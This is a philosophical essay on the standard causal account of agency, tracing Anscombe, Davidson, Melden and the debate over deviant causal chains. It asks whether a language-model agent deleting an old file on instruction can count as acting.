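# The standard account of agency: what it requires, what it assumes, and whether machines can meet it

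## What the standard account says and what its terms mean

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the capacity to act or the use of that capacity. The philosophy of action is largely an attempt to explain how actions differ from events that are nobody's doing, such as rain falling or iron rusting. The standard account of agency is the most widely accepted explanation. It holds that an agent is something that can act intentionally, and that an action is behaviour that the agent's own mental states (beliefs, desires, intentions) cause in the right way. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and the American philosopher Donald Davidson laid its foundations between 1957 and 1971, though they disagreed about much of it. Since about 2004, writers on the ethics of machines have used versions of the account to decide whether a computer can be an agent.

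A clerk who is short of disk space looks through a folder of old customer files, picks one that nobody has opened for years, and deletes it. A language-model agent could do the same job. This is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses steps, uses tools and sees the results to complete a task. When a manager types an instruction to free disk space, the program lists the folders by size, outputs a line describing the customer file as old, issues the delete command and checks how much room there is. Either way the file is gone, as it would be if the disk had failed overnight, but a disk failure is a mere happening. What would make each deletion an action?

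Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the question its best-known form in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), when he asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two examples of an arm going up without the person doing anything: somebody else lifts it by the wrist, or a muscle goes into spasm. Such cases suggest that raising an arm involves some ingredient that the mere rising lacks. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume found it in desires or acts of will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, and their modern successors find it in intentions.

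This common reading of the passage is contested. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) attributes the question to an imagined interlocutor and reads Wittgenstein as rejecting it. The same chapter contains an argument that the search for an ingredient cannot succeed. If the ingredient is an act of willing or intending, that act is itself something a person does, so it needs an ingredient of its own, and so on without end. This regress threatens any view that treats intending as a small inner deed. It is much less of a threat to the standard account, which normally treats an intention as a state that a person is in, like the belief that today is Tuesday, rather than something the person performs. The suspicion that raising an arm may not be a sum of a movement and something else is harder to dismiss, and several later philosophers have built on it.

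We can apply the subtraction to both deletions. If we subtract the file's disappearance from what the clerk did, then on the ordinary view we are left with a wish for more space, a belief that the file was using some, and a decision. If we subtract it from the program's case, we are left with an instruction, a very long series of computations, and a command. The dispute is about whether what is left in the program's case is of the right kind.

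### Three versions under one name

Philosophers of action and writers on machine ethics mean different things by the "standard" account. Within the philosophy of action, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry also distinguishes a standard conception of action from a standard theory.

The standard conception joins two claims. The first is that all other action depends on intentional action, because an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Suppose a clerk deletes an old file that held the only record of a customer's complaint. What the clerk does is intentional under the description "deleting an old file" and unintentional under the description "destroying the record of a complaint". Destroying the record is still something the clerk did, because the same event was intentional under the first description. Some philosophers prefer to count two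 actions here, an intended one that generates an unintended one, but little in what follows depends on the choice. The second claim is that acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. Anscombe and the early Davidson took them to be the same thing; many philosophers now say only that people typically have reasons for what they do intentionally.

The standard conception leaves open what acting for a reason amounts to. A reason explanation accounts for an action by what the agent wanted and believed, or by the agent's purpose. Someone who denies that such explanations are causal can still accept the whole conception. It requires that the clerk was doing something on purpose, such as freeing space, and it requires the same of the program.

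On the standard theory, also known as the causal theory of action, an event is an intentional action if and only if (a) the agent has mental states that make the event reasonable from the agent's own point of view, (b) those states cause the event, and (c) they cause it in the right way. The clerk wants more space and believes that deleting the file will provide it. Together, this desire and belief lead to an intention, which causes the clerk's finger to move. Clause (c) is meant to exclude accidents. If the thought of deleting a customer's file so unnerved the clerk that a hand jerked onto the key, the clerk would not have deleted the file intentionally, even though suitable mental states caused a suitable movement. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain and have not agreed on how to rule it out.

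The standard theory requires the program to have genuine beliefs, desires or intentions of its own, and these must produce the delete command in the right way. This condition is demanding, but it concerns functional organisation, meaning what would cause what. Clauses (a) to (c) do not mention living tissue, free will or feeling. Alfred Mele, one of the theory's main defenders, insists that it was meant to explain intentional action, not free or autonomous action.

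The version used in machine ethics requires more. The technology ethicist Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions for behaviour to count as action open to moral evaluation: the agent has mental states, including an "intending to act"; an outward, bodily event occurs; the mental states cause it; it has an effect; and the effect falls on a recipient that can be helped or harmed. These conditions resemble the standard theory with a recipient added, but Johnson also holds that the intending to act arises from the agent's freedom. The philosopher Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, adds consciousness, arguing that praise and blame make sense only for conscious beings. So, depending on the writer, the clerk must have chosen freely, be conscious, or both, and the program must meet the same requirement. When Behdadi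 and Munthe describe the debate over artificial moral agents as stuck between "standard" and functionalist conceptions, they mean conceptions of moral agency.

These differences affect any argument about whether machines are agents. Proof that a program feels nothing would rule it out as an agent on Himma's version, but would not settle whether it is one under the standard theory. If reasons were proven never to be causes, the standard theory would be refuted for clerks as well as programs, but the standard conception would not.

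### Words that cause confusion

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something. The clerk may have wanted more disk space for months, and known all along that deleting files would provide it, without being settled on deleting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention. On Monday the clerk intends to clear the disk on Friday. On Friday the clerk deletes a file with the intention of freeing space, and also deletes it intentionally. Philosophers have long puzzled over how the three are related.

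Intentionality is the property of being about something, which is different from doing something on purpose. The clerk's belief that the file is old is about the file, and so is the clerk's vague worry that somebody might ask for it. The worry has intentionality even though the clerk does not worry on purpose. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the link between intentionality and ordinary intending only "peripheral".

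Writers on machines have run the two senses of "intentional" together, or at least made it easy for readers to do so. Fabio Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, explains that Himma uses the word in the aboutness sense. Eating is an act and digesting is not, because only eating is accompanied by a mental state about something (what to eat). An advantage of this view is that it includes dogs and cats, which have no language. But aboutness alone is not enough to distinguish actions from other behaviour. If the clerk sneezes while thinking about lunch, a mental state about something accompanies the sneeze, but the sneeze is not an action. The standard theory excludes the sneeze because it requires the mental state to cause the behaviour and make sense of it. Johnson uses "intentionality" in yet another way. Computer systems have it because their designers have made them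 ready to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, even though the systems have no mental states. Johnson can therefore hold, without contradiction, that the program has intentionality but intends nothing.

Even "intentional" in the sense of "on purpose" can be read more or less strongly. On a weak reading, Ferrero explains in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, it means only that behaviour is directed at a goal, perhaps with some inner representation of the goal. A cat stalking a bird qualifies. On a strong reading, the agent must understand goals as goals, know what it is doing and why, be able to plan, and be willing to give reasons and ask for them. The clerk's action is intentional on either reading. The language-model agent is an odd case because it produces plans and reasons on request, which are outward signs of the strong kind, but it is disputed whether it represents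 any goal of its own.

A mental representation is an inner state with content that can be accurate or inaccurate, satisfied or unsatisfied. The clerk's belief that nobody needs the file is inaccurate if a customer is about to sue, and the clerk's desire for space is satisfied once there is room on the disk. The program also has internal states that vary with the state of the disk and can be inaccurate, but so does a fuel gauge, and few people think fuel gauges have beliefs. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists about mental states, who hold that ascribing a belief is correct only if the system has a suitable inner state with suitable content. For a realist, it is far from obvious whether artificial systems count as intentional agents. The main alternative is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational holder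 of beliefs and desires. If successful prediction is enough to justify ascribing beliefs and desires, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious obstacle to counting artificial systems as intentional agents.

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to be bored by filing. It seems to differ from representation, since a state could carry information about a disk without anyone feeling anything. It also differs from awareness of one's reasons. Defenders of the standard theory often add that the beliefs and intentions behind an action need not be conscious at the time, so a clerk who clears out files while thinking about the weekend is still acting.

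Finally, moral agency means being answerable for what one does. Himma counts both people and dogs as agents because both perform acts, and excludes trees because growing leaves is not the result of an act by the tree. Dogs are not moral agents, however, because a moral agent must be able to choose freely and must know right from wrong, which includes recognizing which facts make a moral rule apply. If the clerk deleted a file that the office had a duty to keep, a manager could fairly demand a justification. If a dog chewed through the disk's cable, the dog would have acted, but asking it to justify the act would be pointless. Moral agents are only a subset of agents, so showing that the program cannot bear blame does not show that it cannot act.

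### Acid, thermostats and clerks

The word "agent" also has uses unrelated to the standard account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, its earliest known appearance in English is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. In this broad sense, acid is an agent when it acts on metal, and agency is nearly everywhere. Some philosophers take this usage seriously; *Agents and their actions*, for example, defends the claim that there are inanimate agents. But the broad sense doesn't help with the two deletions, because the clerk, the program and the failing disk all count as agents. Ferrero makes the same objection to defining agency as the capacity to make a difference or cause some change, which would include the sun when it causes sunburn and vinegar when it curdles milk.

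In engineering, an agent is anything that maps inputs to outputs, so an engineer can describe its whole behaviour as a function from the inputs received so far to the next output. A thermostat is an agent in this sense, and so is a program that receives an instruction and emits a delete command. Engineers add a standard of performance. The rational-agent approach, which Tollon takes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, aims for a system that achieves the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected one. Roughly, the designer multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up for each option, and wants the system to take the option with the highest total. For the deletion, that means weighing the value of the extra space against the chance that somebody will need the file. The standard concerns only behaviour, so a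 system can meet it whether or not it has beliefs.

Johnson describes artifacts in almost the same terms, as things that turn input into output like a mathematical function, and concludes that they are not moral agents. The two uses of the word "agent" need not reflect any disagreement about the facts. A company that sells "AI agents" is using the word correctly in the engineering sense, but that doesn't settle whether its products are agents in the philosophical sense.

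That question would be easier to answer if the philosophical account were well established for people. Tollon objects that the usual case against machine agency depends on "unwarranted metaphysical assumptions even in the case of human agents". The objection is aimed directly at the machine-ethics version, which requires phenomenal consciousness, and does not automatically apply to a theory without that requirement. But the standard theory has assumptions of its own: that beliefs and desires are inner states with content, that they cause people's bodies to move, and that when states inside a person cause a movement, the person has thereby done something. Philosophers have disputed each of these assumptions as applied to the clerk. Excluding the program because no beliefs of its own cause its behaviour presumes that the clerk's beliefs cause the clerk's behaviour, while admitting it because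 it has the right causal organisation presumes that this organisation makes the clerk an agent. If the account rests on doubtful assumptions about people, can anyone use it to exclude machines, or to admit them?

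## 1957 to 1971: how reasons came to be treated as causes of action

The claim that people's reasons cause their actions was a minority view when Davidson first defended it in 1963. Buckareff (2014), in *Reasons and Causes*, recalls that many philosophers then thought it obviously mistaken. They accepted that people act for reasons, but thought that giving a person's reason for doing something and giving the cause of an event were different kinds of explanation, much as explaining why a chess player gave up a bishop differs from explaining why the bishop fell off the table. These philosophers were already developing the standard conception without appealing to causes.

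### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe proposed that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social because it starts from a question people ask one another, not from mental states and their effects.

Suppose a colleague asks the clerk, "Why are you deleting that old file?" "To free some space" is an answer of the right kind, so the deletion is intentional. The clerk might instead reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that" or that the movement was involuntary. A clerk who answers "For no particular reason" still accepts the question as a fair one, but reports having little to say in reply.

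Anscombe needed to specify a sense of "Why?" because the word can also be used to request a cause. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" is explaining something he did, and he knows the explanation without investigating, but being startled was not his reason for doing it. Anscombe called it a mental cause and distinguished it from a motive such as revenge. The avenger also cites something in the past (the other man killed his brother), but revenge, unlike being startled, involves ideas of good and harm. Anscombe concluded that a motive is not a cause, though she admitted that some cases are hard to classify, such as putting a thing down because somebody said to.

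Anscombe's main example is a man who moves his arm up and down, which operates a pump, which replenishes a house's water supply, which poisons the people inside. Somebody has contaminated the water, and he knows it. If asked why he is moving his arm, he says that he is pumping. He is pumping to replenish the water supply, and he is replenishing it to poison the people. Anscombe labelled the four descriptions of what he is doing A to D. Each one after the first gives an intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe. In her view, all four describe a single action.

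Many other descriptions of the same arm movement are true but don't belong in the series, such as that he is contracting certain muscles or perhaps tapping out a rhythm. Even a description he knows to be true may not belong. Suppose the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. If he is sincere, he is still poisoning the household, but he is no longer pumping in order to poison them.

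The steps from A to D are connected because the man sees each as a way of achieving the next. Nothing in the series refers to an event inside him that set his arm moving. Anscombe argued that when we call an action intentional we do not mention any extra feature it had at the time, and that it is a mistake to locate the "real" intention in something that starts the movement. We can write out the man's practical reasoning in full: he wants these people dead, poisoned water would kill them, and pumping will deliver it. This sets out an order of means and ends, but it need not report thoughts that passed through his mind. If he has worked the pump every day for years, he may have been thinking about something else. Anscombe also held that he knows what he is doing without observing it, a claim that later became the basis of a rival to the standard theory.

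Anscombe saw a weakness in this account, which is that the man who says he was only doing his job may be lying or deceiving himself. If he can't settle what his intention was just by announcing it, something other than his answer must make one series of descriptions the true one. A causal theorist can say that it is the reason that caused him to act.

### The argument that reasons could not be causes

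A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961) supplied the best-known argument against that candidate. Philosophers call it the logical connection argument, though it is really a family of arguments, which Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, separates with some care. They all begin from David Hume's view that a cause and its effect are distinct existences, so that we can conceive of either occurring without the other. A spark and an explosion of petrol vapour meet this condition. Melden thought that a desire and the action it supposedly causes do not. Simplified a little, the central version runs:

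1. If one thing causes another, the two are distinct existences.
2. If they are distinct existences, it must be possible to describe the cause without referring to the effect.
3. It is impossible to describe a desire to do something without referring to the doing of it.
4. So the desire does not cause the doing.

Melden made a similar point about acts of will. If we can say only that such an act produces a muscle movement, then "the act of will produced the movement" means only that whatever produced the movement produced it, which explains nothing.

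Another version concerns a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. According to Melden, the driver's motive tells us that raising the arm was signalling. It describes the same event more fully and does not identify a separate, earlier one. Since nothing causes itself, Melden concludes that the motive is not a cause.

The third premise is plausible, because it is hard to say which desire the driver had without mentioning signalling. The second is flawed because it moves from a claim about what things are like to a claim about how people can describe them, and Davidson attacked that step.

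### Davidson's two theses

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes his 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", as a reaction against the doctrine that reasons could not cause actions. In that paper he defended an account of what a reason for acting consists of and the claim that such a reason causes the action.

On Davidson's account, a reason explains an action by showing us something the agent saw in it. This requires a pair of mental states, which he called the primary reason: a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include ordinary desires, but also moral views, a sense of duty, economic prejudices and passing whims. They need not be judgements that the action is worth doing. For example, a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it a good idea, even as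 he gives in.

For Davidson, *R* is a primary reason why someone performed action *A* under description *d* only if *R* consists of a pro attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that *A*, under *d*, has that property. The description matters because a reason can explain an action under one description but not under another. Suppose a man comes home and flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. Unknown to him, there is a burglar in the house, and the light alerts the burglar. The man's wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the burglar, even though Davidson counts the two as one event.

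Melden held that a desire makes sense of what a person does. Davidson agreed that a reason places an action in a pattern and shows that the agent saw something in its favor. But he objected that a person can have a reason and do what it recommends without doing it for that reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a man called Larry, who goes to see Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes he can buy one there. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make the trip reasonable, but Larry goes only for the haircut. According to Davidson, this is true because the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused him to go, and the desire for soda did not. The demand that anyone who rejects this explanation supply another is known as Davidson's challenge.

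I think a case in Davidson's own paper is better still, because it bears directly on the problem of the lying or self-deceived pumper. You poison Charles, and you wanted both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. You believe you acted from kindness, but you may be wrong. If people can be mistaken about which of two reasons moved them, their answers to "Why?" cannot make one reason the real one.

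Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson's main argument for the causal thesis is that there is no real alternative. When we say that Larry went *because* he wanted a haircut, causation gives "because" a sense we already understand. Davidson thought that talk of patterns and contexts didn't give it any sense. The strength of his argument depends on how well he surveyed the alternatives.

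### His replies to the objections

The reply to the logical connection argument is that causation relates events, whereas logical connections hold between descriptions of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses sunburn as an example. Nothing counts as a sunburn unless exposure to the sun caused it, so the word "sunburn" has a logical link to the sun. The sun and the burn are still different things, and the sun still causes the burn. Davidson put the point more abstractly. If *A* caused *B*, then "the cause of *B*" is a correct description of *A*, and *A* still caused *B* even though "the cause of *B* caused *B*" is true by logic alone.

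This also answers the driver example. Calling the raised arm a signal may well describe it in terms of its cause, just as calling an injury a burn does. The reason is still distinct from the action it caused.

One might insist that every cause must have *some* description that leaves out its effect. Desires probably meet even that condition. Cam notes that we can identify a desire by its date, such as the desire somebody acquired at noon. Cam adds that if desires are brain states, they also have neurological descriptions, though matching these to our ordinary descriptions of desires would be extremely hard.

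On a stronger version of the objection, wanting to turn on the light *means* being disposed to do whatever one believes will turn it on. The want and the belief would then entail the action, just as being soluble and being placed in water entail dissolving. Davidson replied that desires are more than dispositions of this kind, since they also show in feelings and other behaviour. Cam argues that Davidson never properly established this and did not need to, because, for the reason already given, an entailment that holds under one pair of descriptions does not rule out causation. I think Cam is right about that.

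Some philosophers also objected that beliefs and desires are states, and that only events can be causes. Davidson replied that people say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, which is also a state. He conceded that some event must also be involved in such cases, and in the driver's case he identified it as the driver noticing the turn coming up.

Hume had also taught that causes fall under general laws, and there seems to be no law that people who want haircuts go to the barber. Davidson thought nobody would ever find an exact law in those terms, but he denied that one was necessary. If a hurricane reported in Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported in Wednesday's *Tribune*, some law presumably covers the two events, but it won't be stated in terms of newspapers, and probably not in terms of hurricanes either. Likewise, the laws that cover reasons and actions might be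 neurological or physical. In 1970 Davidson developed this idea into a general theory of mind called anomalous monism, which had its own difficulties.

Finally, Melden feared that if desires caused our movements, we would be helpless victims of what goes on inside us. Davidson thought this fear arose because we tend to imagine an agent behind every cause, and so conclude that if the person didn't cause the action, something else must have been in charge. But some causes, including a person's own beliefs and desires, have no agent behind them.

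Together these replies show only that reasons *could* be causes. The claim that they are causes depends entirely on the case of Larry and Charles. This may be why D'Oro, in *Reasons and causes*, argues that the arguments within the philosophy of action cannot fully explain the success of the causal view, and attributes that success to a change in philosophers' assumptions about philosophy itself.

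### Meeting the challenge without causes

George Wilson and Scott Sehon, among others, have since taken up the challenge. They hold that reason explanations are teleological, meaning that they explain an action by its goal, and that such explanations do not reduce to causal ones. On this view, Larry went to Gus's *in order to* get a haircut. On its own, this seems to restate the fact we wanted explained, so Guido Löhrer and Sehon added a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Mary eats some asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. She would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had not been healthy, so health was her reason. On the teleological view, her goals make these counterfactual claims true, without any causal relation between her mental states and her movements.

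The test works for Larry as described. He would still have gone if Gus had run out of soda, but he would have stayed at home if Gus had given up cutting hair. Now suppose that Larry goes for the haircut, but that if he had not needed one, he would have noticed his thirst and gone for a soda instead. The haircut is still his reason for going, but it is no longer true that he would have stayed at home without that reason.

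A defender of Sehon can ask more searching questions. Once in the shop, would Larry have left satisfied with a soda and no haircut? If Gus's had been closed, would he have looked for another barber or for a grocer? The answers do seem to reveal what he was trying to do, but then no simple formula about what would have happened otherwise identifies the real reason. Causal theorists who define causation as simple counterfactual dependence have the same problem with backup causes.

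Carl Ginet offers a different answer that doesn't rely on irreducible goals. On his account, Larry makes the trip while intending to get a haircut by making it, and this intention identifies his reason whether or not it causes anything. Capraru defends the causal theory but grants, in *Why are people often rational?*, that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have met Davidson's challenge. If they have, the argument from lack of alternatives no longer works in the form Davidson gave it.

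Capraru replaces that argument with another. People very often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their behaviour from their reasons. This is unsurprising if reasons cause actions, but otherwise it looks like a huge coincidence. Saying that the agent intends the action to satisfy a desire does not help, because we can still ask why people so regularly perform the actions that will satisfy their desires. Wilson's response to a closely related question was that it is a fundamental fact about agency that someone who sees no goal an action might serve will not even try to perform it. That may be true, but it does not explain the pattern, and causal theorists offer an explanation.

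Capraru also uses the counterfactuals against those who rely on them. On one well-known theory, *A* causes *B* if, roughly, *B* would not have happened without *A*. Someone who holds that theory and agrees that Larry would not have gone if he had not wanted a haircut must also accept that the desire was a cause. Sehon can reply that not all dependence is causal. If my sister had not had a child, I would not be an uncle, but the birth did not set off any process that reached me and made me one. That is a fair point, but it is less convincing about Larry, because something had to make his legs move.

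Capraru separates the claim that our reasons cause our actions from the stronger claim that causing the action is what *makes* something the reason for it. The match between reasons and actions most directly supports the weaker claim, which Wilson has suggested he could accept. But the standard theory needs the stronger claim. Capraru offers a version of the new argument for the stronger claim too, but presents the whole case as a way of returning the burden of proof to the other side, which seems the right aim.

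In *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, Baril (2020) is sympathetic to non-causal theories but complains that recent versions also lack an account of what it is for agents to control their behaviour. Baril tries to build one from the agent's disposition to endorse what he or she is doing. On balance, the causal theory better explains why reasons and actions go together, but it is no longer the only theory that addresses Larry's case.

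### Actions as events

The 1963 paper was about explaining actions. In "Agency" (1971), Davidson asked which events in a person's life are actions. He considered three ways a person might spill coffee: on purpose, by emptying the cup on purpose in the mistaken belief that it holds tea, or because someone else jogs their hand. The person spills the coffee in all three cases but acts only in the first two, because only in those are they doing something intentionally.

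Davidson concluded from cases like these that what a person did is an action if and only if it was intentional under some description, and the standard conception uses this test. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius. Because Polonius is the man behind the curtain, there was only one killing, and it was Hamlet's action under either description. Mistakes such as misreading a sign also count as actions, because a person who misreads a sign is intentionally reading it.

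It follows that an action is an action however it is described, but it may be intentional under one description and not under another. Actions therefore form a class of events, but intentional actions do not form a separate class, since the same event would have to be both inside and outside it.

In the burglar example, a man moves his finger, which flips the switch, which turns on the light, which alerts the burglar. We can therefore say that he flipped the switch, turned on the light and alerted the burglar. Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect, because we can stretch our description of what somebody did to include more of its consequences, or squeeze it back to the movement of a finger. The effect applies only if the person did something intentionally. If an officer presses a button to call for tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks a ship, the officer has sunk the ship.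 If a wave throws him against the same button and the ship sinks, he has not sunk it.

Davidson held that the man with the burglar did only one thing. He argued for this with the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand in the way that will cause his death, she has nothing left to do. So her killing him is the same action as her moving her hand, described by its result. Davidson generalised: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

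That sentence can easily mislead, as Davidson said in a note added in 1979. He accepted that people build dams and murder one another, but he claimed that when they do, their actions are movements of their bodies, which we describe by their effects. He also used "movement" broadly, to include standing still and mental acts such as deciding and computing, though he admitted that the mental acts were troublesome.

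Davidson identifies the queen's killing of the king with the movement of her hand, so if she moved her hand on Monday and the king died on Thursday, the killing was over while he was still alive. Davidson knew about this puzzle and later changed his solution to it. Alvin Goldman's rival account (1970) does not identify the killing with the hand movement. For Goldman, flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are separate actions, and the intentional ones generate the rest. His account therefore allows the killing and the movement to differ in timing. Goldman was also a causal theorist, and on both accounts the man alerted the burglar only because he did something intentionally.

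In "Agency", Davidson looked for an account of what makes a bodily movement an action that did not rely on the notion of intention, and gave up the search. The standard theory comes from combining this paper with his 1963 paper, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. "Agency" ties action to intentional action, and the 1963 paper adds the primary reason as the cause. Davidson never quite stated this combined theory himself. His 1963 conditions were only necessary ones, because a desire and a belief can cause a matching movement by accident. A footnote in that paper anticipated a full set of sufficient conditions, but by 1973 he had concluded that nobody would find them.

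## 1973 to 1992: causes that go wrong, and the place of intentions

The problem of deviant causal chains, like the one in which the clerk's hand jerked onto the key, changed Davidson's mind. In his best-known example, from "Freedom to Act" (1973), a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens without his choosing to let go.

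The climber's movement meets the first two conditions of the standard theory. Letting go would get him what he wants, he knows this, and the want and the knowledge together cause his hands to open. But his hands open involuntarily, so he performs no action. A definition with only these two conditions would wrongly imply that he dropped his partner on purpose.

The definition needs a further causal condition even though the climber knows that he didn't let go on purpose, because an agent can be wrong about whether he acted. Pears describes such a case in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*. A gunman is about to squeeze the trigger, unaware that an accident has severed the nerve to his finger. At that moment lightning strikes nearby and sends a current down the nerve, and the finger moves exactly as he intended. He would sincerely claim to have moved it, but he would be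 wrong, because whether he moved it depends on what made the finger move.

In other cases the causal chain goes wrong after the bodily movement. Roderick Chisholm imagined a nephew who intends to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While driving to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Davidson borrowed a similar story from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. Unlike the climber, both men certainly act, since one drives a car and the other fires a gun. But under the simple definition the killings are also intentional, because each man's intention to kill caused what he did, and what he did caused the death he wanted.

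Philosophers call the climber's case basic deviance and the other two consequential deviance. A basic action is, roughly, something a person can do without doing something else first, such as opening a hand. Basic deviance therefore threatens the account of what an action is, while consequential deviance threatens only the account of which results a person brings about intentionally. Davidson was unsure whether anyone could solve the problem of the pigs, but he thought the climber's problem "insurmountable".

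### Following the plan

The obvious reply is that the pigs were no part of the gunman's plan, because he expected the bullet to kill the victim. David Armstrong had already proposed that the causal chain must at least roughly match the agent's reasoning about how to get the result. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser later made following a plan one of several conditions in a full analysis of intentional action (1994). This condition also excludes the nephew's case, because he planned to kill his uncle at home, not on the road.

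What happens doesn't have to match the agent's plan exactly, though. Pears describes a field gun whose shells always drift to the right. The gunsight compensates, but the gunner doesn't know about the drift. He thinks that the barrel points straight at the target and that the shell flies straight, and he is wrong about both. He still hits the target intentionally. Pears also describes a rifleman who aims too far left by mistake but kills his enemy because a crosswind corrects the shot. Pears would hesitate to call this killing intentional without adding that the rifleman was lucky. The gunner's method works every time, whereas the rifleman's bad aim and the crosswind happened to cancel out. So reliability matters as well as the plan, and Mele and Moser's analysis includes conditions on both.

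Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that writing a plan into the gunman's intention changes the example. The original gunman intended to kill his enemy, but the revised one intends to kill him with a bullet in the chest. Di Nucci also argues that someone can always build a new deviant case around the more detailed plan. Perhaps the bullet hits the chest, a bulletproof vest stops it, and the impact knocks the victim onto a knife. If we add more detail to exclude the knife, we soon credit gunmen with plans that nobody has. The first objection is weak, since Bennett's gunman was from the start trying to kill the man by shooting him. The second is stronger, although a reliability condition partly answers it, because nobody can count on there being a knife.

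None of this helps with the climber. Suppose he did plan to let go by opening his hand, and his hand opened. People don't plan the nerve impulses and muscle contractions that come before a simple movement, so, as Pears points out, the plan includes nothing at that stage that the actual causes could match or fail to match. At most the climber has a general intention that whatever normally opens a hand should open this one. Pears concedes that on this reading matching the plan is almost the same as reliability.

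### Between the intention and the hand

In Davidson's story, the climber has a want and a belief but never intends to let go. We could exclude him by requiring an intention, but Davidson saw that this kind of move would not help much. If the belief and the want must cause a further want, to loosen the hold, we have to ask how they caused it and how it caused the loosening. Either link could be deviant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly tells a version in which the climber intends to loosen his grip and this intention unnerves him.

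Mele (1992) answered that forming the intention must be the *proximate* cause of the action, with nothing in between. In the climber's case an attack of nerves comes in between, so he does not let go intentionally. But something always comes between an intention and a moving hand, if only a signal travelling down the arm. A defender can reply that the action begins with the signal, so nothing comes between the action and the intention. Another version of Pears's lightning story causes trouble for this reply, because the causal chain goes wrong after the signal leaves the brain. In this version the gunman's brain does send out the impulse to move his finger, the impulse attracts the lightning, and the lightning restarts the signal on the far side of the cut. The intention is as close to the outgoing impulse as it ever is, yet Pears thinks there is a strong case for denying that the man moved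 his finger intentionally.

Christopher Peacocke (1979) and John Bishop (1989) looked instead at whether the movement is sensitive to what the agent intends and to information about what needs doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to the climber. His hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch fastening it to his hips. Someone letting go on purpose would have adjusted to both.

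Markus Schlosser (2007) made a related point about content, meaning what a mental state is about. He argued that the climber's intention causes his hands to open only by way of nervousness, which isn't about anything, so the intention does not cause the movement in virtue of its content. Torbjörn Tännsjö replied that much ordinary action also runs through parts without content. When someone kicks a ball, for example, many small movements of the leg just happen. Di Nucci adds that Schlosser never argues for the claim that nervousness cuts off the influence of content, but treats it as trivial.

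Sensitivity holds up better in this exchange than Schlosser's version does. The small movements of the leg may not be about anything, but they would have been different if the person had wanted to chip the ball instead of driving it. The climber's trembling, by contrast, would have been much the same whatever way of letting go he had in mind.

A harder case involves a second agent. Di Nucci imagines that Ian shoots at Jen, and that an invisible superhero takes hold of the bullet halfway and steers it exactly where Ian meant it to go. Everything happens as Ian planned, but Di Nucci denies that Ian killed her. Similarly, suppose an unseen helper reads the climber's intention and works his hand muscles to carry it out, adjusting for sticky ropes and latches. The hand is now perfectly sensitive to the intention, but it is still doubtful that the climber is the one letting go. A causal theorist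 can require that the causal route from intention to movement not pass through anybody else's actions. But a mechanical implant that did the same job would hardly make us doubt that the climber was acting, and it is hard to explain why the helper should matter without relying on the idea of somebody doing something, which the theory is supposed to explain.

### Guidance while it happens

Harry Frankfurt (1978) thought that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it as it occurs. He thought others were wrong to look at what came before it. Di Nucci quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with the speed and direction and never touches anything, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. The climber, by contrast, can't tighten his grip or choose how fast the rope runs once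 his nerves take over.

This gives the right answer about the climber and a reason for it. Frankfurt offered guidance as a rival to causal theories, but several causal theorists adopted it. Kieran Setiya, for instance, requires that the desire to do something keep guiding the behaviour after starting it. Di Nucci argues that adopting guidance concedes defeat, because if control is necessary for action, the right causal history is not sufficient. That is true of a theory that mentions only earlier causes, but less clearly true of one in which the intention keeps operating throughout the movement. Di Nucci himself allows that guidance may consist of causal mechanisms, but he denies that those mechanisms must be mental states with the right content.

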